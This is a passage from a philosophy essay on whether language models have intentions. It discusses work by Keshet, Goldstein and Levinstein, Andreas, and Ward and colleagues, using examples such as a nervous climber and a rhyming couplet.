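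The third premise depends partly on how models learn. Keshet describes training as predicting human-written text, with sampling only afterwards, but this leaves out training in which the model generates text. He also finds no evidence that models attribute actions to themselves. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude's answers about whether it had meant to say "bread" depended partly on an earlier internal state. These answers are relevant evidence, but they don't establish ownership in Keshet's sense because they could be false and could have simpler explanations.

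A functionalist would reply that a state is an intention if it has the right causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not make states meaningful to the system. But functionalists usually also care about the causes inside a system, which can differ between systems with the same outputs. The two sides would still disagree about whether any causal organisation could be enough for meaning, and evidence about what sustains a line of verse cannot settle that.

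### Agents with written plans

Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of mental representation and argue that language models satisfy the main conditions these theories set, such as carrying information about the world and using it to produce behaviour. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require.

Some of the best evidence for those who count model states as intentions comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent may write a list of steps for a task, follow it, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to describe the agent's current plan as its intention. This does not settle whether the written list sustains the agent's work, and the same question arises about a model's written reasoning.

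Goldstein and Levinstein raise several doubts about these agents:

- A user sets the goal. This seems the least serious doubt, since a cook who makes soup because a customer ordered it still intends to make soup.
- An agent often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. That matters for lasting goals but much less for an action within one session.
- Training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt, rather than a coherent set of aims.

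They consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in a question leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to explain both answers by a single goal. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one session does not need to care about a poem that another agent wrote. A second reply is that the outputs vary but serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The first reply is more useful here because an intention to finish a line has to last only as long as the line. Differences between conversations are therefore no objection to it, though changes within the line would be.

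The paper also distinguishes two approaches to the mind. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Representationalists require internal states with suitable causal roles. Basic deviance is easier to describe on the representationalist approach, because the nervous climber's hand opens just as it would have if he had let go on purpose. An interpretationist has to look at what the climber would have done in other circumstances, for instance if the rope had been stickier.

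*Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which Williams wrote with Nina Rajcic and others, responds to the many philosophers who deny that AI models can be artists because making art requires intentions and current models have none. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for artistic authorship. It concludes that all three may arise in at least some models, so any remaining barrier to their being artists probably lies elsewhere.

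This conclusion is compatible with Williams's doubts about commitment, since "may arise" is a modest claim. A poet can also intend to write a funny couplet before settling on its last word. But showing that a model intends to write a poem would not show that this intention sustained the writing of any particular line.

### Whose intention sustains the text

A model might represent an intention without having it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever is likely to have written a text. These representations influence what the model writes next, much as the states themselves would have influenced the writer.

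Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets even where they conflict. Each article has one author, whose type is not marked. He trained a small network, with an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. A linear probe identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. When he started the network from the average state for the first type of author, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

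He also cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit's activity predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, although the network was not trained on ratings. Fixing that unit at a high value made the network write positive reviews, and a low value made it write negative ones.

Suppose such a network writes a glowing review of trousers that nobody has worn. The network's representation of an intention to praise might be sustaining the review, though no customer's intention is. A novelist writing a villain's letter also represents someone else's intention, to deceive its recipient, but she has her own intention to write the letter. It is unclear whether the network has anything corresponding to the novelist's intention.

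Searle and Mele would probably treat the represented intention differently. On Searle's account, the customer's intention to praise the trousers requires that *this very intention* cause the words. The network's state represents the customer's intention but is not that intention, so the represented intention is not satisfied when the state causes the words. Mele does not make this requirement part of an intention's content. If the state starts the review, keeps it favourable and adjusts the words to that end, it does much of what a proximal intention does. He would still need to know whether the network is settled on praising the trousers or only represents someone who is.

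Andreas himself denies that the toy network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He says a language model begins without committing to any particular set of beliefs, and each token it samples adds information about the supposed author. The author may therefore become definite only as the text goes on. Similarly, in the invented couplet, sampling "like" made "rabbit" the likely ending. In both cases, a state could begin to sustain the text partway through even if no such state had started it.

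The user's intention is another candidate for what sustains the model's writing. When a user asks for a couplet, she causes the model to write one, and her request remains in the text. But if she silently loses interest after the second word, the model keeps writing. Her intention started the writing, while the stored request may help to sustain it.

### Intention in causal models

Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention using causal models, without looking for a particular internal state. Causal models are diagrams of variables and their effects on one another, to which they add variables for an agent's decisions and for how good the results are for the agent. Roughly, they say an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it in advance would make some other choice at least as good as the one it made.

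Suppose being rid of the weight is worth 10 to the climber, and nothing else matters to him. Letting go is then worth 10 and holding on is worth 0. If the weight were certain to disappear whatever he did, holding on would also be worth 10. So if he lets go, he intends to be rid of the weight. The falling rope may also make a noise, but if only the noise were certain whatever he did, holding on would still be worth 0, so he does not intend the noise.

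The definition helps separate aims from side effects, and researchers can apply it to a language model through its behaviour. They can tell the model that a result will happen whatever it chooses and see whether it changes its choice.

But this simple model of the climber cannot detect basic deviance, because it uses the same variable for whether he lets go and for his decision to let go. If his fingers open from fright, the modeller must either record this as a decision, which gives the wrong answer, or leave it out. The wild pigs case is easier to include because the stampede comes after the gunman's decision and can have its own variable.

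A modeller could add the earlier steps, so that the climber decides to form an intention, the intention causes fright and the fright opens his hand. Under the definition, he would then correctly count as intending his hand to open. But the definition still would not show that he didn't open it intentionally, because it tests which outcomes give him a reason for his decision, not whether the decision took effect in the right way. If the model included fright as his only means of letting go, guaranteeing the fright would make forming the intention unnecessary, so the fright would count as intended too. The modeller could avoid this by including only what the climber expects, but the diagram would then omit the step where the fault occurs.

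The same limitation applies to a rhyming line. If a disruption makes the model write "rabbit" by luck, repeated runs will probably show that the model is unreliable. If the disruption produces "rabbit" every time, the model's output may look the same as that of a model that plans the word. Researchers would have to intervene on the stored word itself to tell the two apart.
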